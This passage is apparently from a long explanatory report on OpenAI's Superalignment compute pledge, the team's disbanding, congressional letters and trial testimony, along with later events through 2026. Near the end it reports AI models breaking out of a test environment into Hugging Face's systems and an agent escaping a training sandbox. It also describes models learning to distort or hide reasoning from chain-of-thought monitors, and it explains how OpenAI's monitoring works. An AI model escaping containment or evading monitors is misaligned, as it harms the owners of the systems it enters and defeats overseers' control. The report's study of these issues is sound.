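The people who spoke to Kahn feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has already earned, and at OpenAI it could be most of a person's wealth. Departing employees had to sign a separation agreement with a strict non-disparagement clause, and OpenAI had told employees that they would lose their vested equity if they refused. If they signed and later criticised OpenAI in public, or even acknowledged that the clause existed, the company could take the equity back.

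The news site Vox revealed these terms in May 2024. Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never used it to take back anyone's equity and was correcting its exit paperwork, and he invited former employees worried about what they had signed to contact him. The threat was enough to keep people quiet, so the fact that OpenAI had never enforced the clause would have been little comfort to someone deciding whether to speak.

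The agreements make the public record harder to interpret. A former employee's silence about the compute is almost no evidence either way, and a friendly farewell is weak evidence that the person had no complaints. Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders also cannot tell how close each one was to the budget decisions or whether some of them bore a grudge. Still, anyone who held OpenAI equity had a financial reason to protect the company's reputation. People who risk their own money to contradict an employer's public promise deserve a fair amount of credence, particularly when six of them agree and the employer does not reply.

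Leike's thread is valuable because he complained about compute under his own name while the terms were still in force. His complaint matches what the anonymous sources said four days later, but he did not say how far the team's compute fell short of the 20%, so that part of the story depends on the anonymous sources.

### Where the researchers went

Leike joined Anthropic, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who left in August 2024. Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence. He said in his deposition that its purpose was "a new and different kind of research" and did not elaborate. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* reported that the company had raised more than $3 billion at a valuation of $32 billion.

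Many of the people who had done the team's research also left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until he quit in April 2024, estimated that the number of people there working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16, Goldman reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). The departures she listed include Collin Burns, the first-named contributor to the weak-to-strong paper; Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had helped lead the work on prover-verifier games; Jeffrey Wu, a core contributor to the interpretability paper; and Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov.

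Kokotajlo did not think the departures were coordinated. He described "people sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, and said that those who worried most about AGI had less and less influence. He also described a chilling effect on research about AGI's risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff were gaining more say over what researchers could publish. His figures are one critic's estimate and cover safety and governance staff across OpenAI, not the Superalignment team alone. A spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk, but did not offer a different count.

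Some of the work continued under other managers. Kokotajlo said several former members of the team had moved to groups where they could pursue similar projects. OpenAI also set up a safety and security committee in May 2024 to advise on critical decisions across its projects. But no single group took over both the team's staff and its public goal, so it was harder for outsiders to tell how much of the July plan was still under way.

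OpenAI had justified the team by saying that superintelligence might arrive within the decade, so it could hardly argue that the loss mattered less because the problem was distant. Goldman noted that three leading AI researchers, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, did consider the fear of AGI overblown and thought the technology was decades away.

OpenAI broke up a second group in October 2024, the AGI Readiness team, which had worked on policy to help OpenAI and society prepare for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced that he was leaving and that the company would move the group's members to other teams. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

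### Testimony in *Musk v. Altman*

Musk's lawsuit came to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. He accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports. Two former OpenAI employees gave sworn evidence that touched on the team.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI Readiness, testified for Musk's side on 7 May. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she had seen OpenAI shift its focus from research toward commercial products. After Altman's return, she worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. When OpenAI dissolved her team, she looked for similar work elsewhere in the company, did not find it and left. She told the jury that it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission "without that kind of work being done". According to the report,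 she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would also disband the Superalignment team, but the company had told that team's members in May of that year.

In cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous amounts of compute, such as the company got through its deals with Microsoft. Campbell agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer fits poorly with the July plan, which assumed that alignment research would itself need vast amounts of compute. She had not been a member of the Superalignment team, and her answer does not show how much compute it received.

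Sutskever testified on 11 May. Piedmont Exedra reported that he described the team's task as finding technical ways to keep "unbelievably powerful AI" controlled and safe, and called this "the most important work for the long term". According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he said Altman's behaviour did not help OpenAI achieve any large goal, including safe AGI. Neither outlet reports that he gave a figure for the team's compute. His interests as a witness were mixed because he had tried to remove Altman but still held a stake in OpenAI he valued at about $7 billion.

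OpenAI called Zico Kolter as a witness. Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined its board in August 2024, three months after the team was disbanded. He testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. His figure is not comparable with Kokotajlo's 16, because he counted teams that build guardrails, write policies for models and investigate misuse, while Kokotajlo counted people who worked on the long-term risks of AGI.

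The trial was unlikely to settle what happened to the compute. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had warned the lawyers at the start: "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." The Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that she told them to keep to Musk's claims about the charitable mission. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the case was decided on a filing deadline, the court made no finding on whether OpenAI had kept its promise to the Superalignment team.

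## Congress asks about the pledge, and what followed to December 2026

Two months after Kahn reported in Fortune (2024) that the Superalignment team never got its promised compute, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked OpenAI whether it meant to keep the pledge. Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 and requested answers by 13 August. Nine days after the letter, OpenAI replied that it was upholding its commitment, but it described a slightly different commitment from the one it had published.

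### Three letters from Congress

The senators' first question, of twelve, was whether OpenAI would honour its promise "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage safety research was getting. Their footnotes cited the July 2023 post and Kahn's report. They also asked about exit agreements, cybersecurity and outside testing, including whether government agencies could test OpenAI's next foundation model before its release.

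The senators had paraphrased the pledge loosely. They left out the words "secured to date", which made the promise much larger because OpenAI had kept adding compute. They also replaced superintelligence alignment with "AI safety", which made the promise much easier to keep. They asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI was not honouring the pledge, so the company could say it was honouring the pledge without giving a number.

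Senator Charles Grassley (2024) wrote on 1 August about non-disclosure agreements that might keep employees from talking to regulators. He asked for the revised agreements, the number of employees who had sought to give information to federal authorities, and the number of investigations by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. He mentioned the Superalignment team once, in passing, and did not ask about its compute. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had voided its non-disparagement provisions in May, according to the Press Herald (2024).

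A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote about whistleblowers and Altman's conflicts of interest (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked how many reports OpenAI had received through an anonymous hotline introduced in March 2024, and how many of those had reached the board. They also raised Altman's investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. One was a chip developer, and OpenAI had signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips. They drew on what OpenAI had told the five senators about the hotline and the exit agreements.

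### How OpenAI restated the promise

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed that reply on 31 July. Altman repeated its main point in a post on X dated 1 August, which NDTV (2024) reproduced.

| | July 2023 post | Kwon's letter | Altman's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20% | "at least 20 percent" | "at least 20%" |
| Of what | "the compute we've secured to date" | "the computing resources we had secured" | "the computing resources" |
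| Period | "the next four years" | "a multi-year period" | none given |
| Purpose | "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" | "AI safety" | "safety efforts" |
| Recipients | the Superalignment team as "chief basic research bet", with many other teams contributing | "not just to a specific team" | "across the entire company" |

The change of purpose matters most. The 2023 post described superintelligence alignment as a research problem that current techniques would not solve. "AI safety" can also cover content filters, misuse investigations and tests before each launch. A business with a popular chatbot has to pay for much of this anyway, so under Kwon's wording OpenAI might keep its promise without doing any extra research on superintelligence.

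The original promise falls due in July 2027, but the new wording covers "a multi-year period", so there is no date on which anyone could call it broken. The words "at least" sound more generous but add little, because OpenAI has never explained how it measures the 20%.

Kwon kept the limit to compute that OpenAI "had secured" by July 2023. The limit is easy to miss in a reply to senators who had asked about OpenAI's computing resources in general, and NDTV reported without the limit that the company would allocate 20% "of its computing resources". Altman also dropped the limit, though he introduced his version with "as we said last july".

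Kwon also wrote that the pledge was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". OpenAI had better support for denying that the compute belonged to one team, because Leike had said the same in August 2023, well before there was any dispute. But Leike was referring to any group working on superintelligence alignment, which is a narrower category than safety.

X users made the opposite mistake in a note preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024). They quoted Altman's phrase about the entire company and objected that OpenAI had promised the compute specifically to the effort led by Sutskever and Leike. They were right about what the compute was for but too strict about who could receive it.

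### Stein-Perlman's charge and his correction

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, called OpenAI's account "straightforward gaslighting". He thought Kwon was denying that the company had ever committed compute to the Superalignment team. As far as he knew, everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood the pledge as a commitment to the team. He later added a correction, quoting the second wording in the 2023 post and accepting that the promise was for superintelligence alignment, not the team.

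After the correction, his first charge no longer stands, but he had other objections. He did not think that superintelligence alignment included post-training (the tuning that turns a raw model into a product), near-term safety work or the work of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses dangerous capabilities. He also argued that OpenAI had broken the spirit of its commitment by denying the Superalignment team both the compute and a plan for when it would arrive. He conceded that, read literally, the pledge might not require OpenAI to provide any compute until 2027.

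Stein-Perlman added that the team's shortage of compute was not caused by other safety work needing it. OpenAI could have answered this by naming the groups that had received compute for superintelligence alignment and stating how much each had used. Kwon's passage on the pledge ends with the assurance that "we continue to uphold this commitment", but it gives neither the names nor the amounts, and it does not describe the steps the senators had asked about.

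He also blamed OpenAI for letting people confuse 20% of its compute with 20% of what it had in July 2023, arguing that a company is partly responsible when its announcement confuses most readers and it does not correct them. That seems fair, especially as Altman's post made the confusion worse.

OpenAI does not appear to have published any figures on the pledge since. The best-known number comes from an investigation by The New Yorker, which found that the team received only 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. Growth in OpenAI's total compute would not be enough to explain such a low share. Even if the total had quadrupled during the team's ten months, a fifth of the July 2023 amount would still have been 5% of it. But the 1–2% figure matches the "1% or 2%" that one of Kahn's sources used as an example,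 so it may not be independent evidence.

### Safety work without a separate team

Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, wrote that critics had good reason to doubt whether OpenAI would give safety enough priority after folding the team into its wider research arm. There was also a case for the change, because alignment researchers who work alongside the people training new models can try their methods on those models early and have a better chance of getting them adopted.

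The new structure also makes the pledge much harder to audit. If a training run makes a model both more capable and better behaved, OpenAI could count the run's compute as alignment work or as ordinary development. With a separate team, outsiders could at least have asked for that team's budget.

OpenAI's later safety and mission teams did not replace the Superalignment team. The company disbanded AGI Readiness, which worked on policy, in October 2024. Mission Alignment, a small team formed in September 2024 to promote OpenAI's stated mission among staff and the public, lasted until early 2026. Several senior alignment staff and the head of ethics also left in 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

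### The 20% monitoring overhead

OpenAI published a 20% figure for safety compute in August 2026, but it measures something different from the pledge. In July, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. It paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and expanded its monitoring, as described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

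The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a fragment of text) it generates. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, which must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

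OpenAI said the monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, rather than adjusting the model. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, along with all other use of Astra with tools. If OpenAI had 1,000 chips and 300 of them were running inference under this system, monitoring would take the equivalent of another 60 chips, or 6% of the total. The real share is unknown because OpenAI did not disclose how much of its compute it monitors, as The Next Web pointed out.

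So the monitoring overhead rises and falls with the monitored work, whereas the pledge was a fixed amount of compute for solving a research problem. OpenAI could still argue that some of the overhead counts toward the pledge. In its 2023 post, it expected other teams to help by scaling alignment methods up to deployment, and its plan included automated searches for bad behaviour. Under Kwon's wording, all of the overhead would count.

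On that wording, monitoring alone might be enough to meet the pledge. OpenAI's compute grew so much in 2024 and 2025 that the amount it pledged in 2023 was probably little more than 1% of the new total. Monitoring would use that much once it covered inference equal to about 6% of the total. OpenAI may therefore be using more compute for safety than it promised while doing much less of the research it promised.

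### What OpenAI's chief scientist thinks is unsolved

On 6 September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, 2026). He mentioned neither the 20% pledge nor the July 2027 deadline.

Pachocki considers generalization the fundamental difficulty, as the Superalignment team did. As models become smarter, they face situations less and less like those in their training, and developers cannot be sure that the values they taught will carry over. In one current method, an AI grader rewards a model during reinforcement learning for following a written specification. This can work very well on average, but it depends on training covering the right situations. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents followed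 a rule against manipulating people but not the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

The other method tries to draw out good behaviour that the model has already learned from human text. This can fail when developers then train the model hard on very difficult goals, because the model can learn to distort its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. This is also a problem for weak-to-strong generalization, which relies on what a model learned in pre-training too. Burns and colleagues did not test whether their results hold under this kind of training.

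Pachocki does not expect a theory of generalization soon without help from more powerful AI, so he considers it very important to check models empirically. OpenAI's main tool is chain-of-thought monitoring, or reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The company tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training does not directly encourage the model to hide bad intentions there. Leike had wanted to keep validation separate from training for much the same reason.

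This separation is becoming harder to maintain. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Pachocki reported that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method was "progressively diminishing", though he thought researchers might be able to repair it, partly by training monitors that read the network's internal activity. He also wrote that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. That can be true even as monitoring weakens, but a company has less reason to trust its own measurements of alignment when it can see less of a model's reasoning.

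### The automated researcher in 2026

OpenAI still plans to use AI to help with alignment. Pachocki lists building "an automated AI researcher" and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" among the company's priorities. This is close to the July 2023 plan, except that Leike's team aimed to make such a researcher trustworthy and left developing its capabilities to others. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI now directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, because it considers this the only way to stay at the frontier.

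Mowshowitz's old objection, that the plan starts by building the dangerous system, has therefore become stronger. In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarised Pachocki as admitting that developers can steer progress and have so far steered it largely towards self-improvement and automated alignment researchers. Pachocki argues in defence that alignment has usually advanced alongside general progress. For example, RLHF was essential to the first AI assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only with reasoning models.

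OpenAI published figures on its own research the same day. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and by mid-August the median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on running models. Fortune (2026) reported that some teams had stopped holding office hours because agents handled much of the troubleshooting. But people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and researchers gave agents very little high-level planning.

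Leike expected automation to happen in roughly this order, with engineering first and vaguer work later. By his timetable, the automated researcher should have been mostly finished by July 2026, provided models were capable enough. In September, people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

The remaining work may be harder to automate. Pachocki wrote that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure. Alignment research requires both kinds. If researchers can count how often a model deceives its users, agents can try one remedy after another and keep whatever lowers the count. But no such score exists for which of two research proposals is more promising, so developers have little to use in training models to make that judgment better.

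An automated researcher that is good mainly at measurable tasks could fix known faults quickly. It would help less with finding a way to align superintelligence, where nobody has a reliable measure of success and a flawed proposal may look convincing. People would still have to choose the direction of the research, and they would have far more proposals to read.

### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that keeping people in control was a reason both to continue building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

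Altman and Brockman also wrote that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This is a change from 2023, when OpenAI presented alignment as the way to steer and control systems much smarter than people. If they are right, the company could meet its four-year goal and still have good reason not to build such a system.

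They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It is a convenient shared measure, but Pachocki's September essay gives a reason for caution, arguing that an AI system can be very dangerous if it surpasses people in enough areas, even if it doesn't match them at everything. Much of a reasoning model's ability also comes from later reinforcement learning, which a text-prediction score may not capture. Altman and Brockman partly allowed for this by making the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

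The proposal comes closer than anything in the July 2023 post to the binding commitment Geoffrey Miller had demanded. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. The company had also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not.
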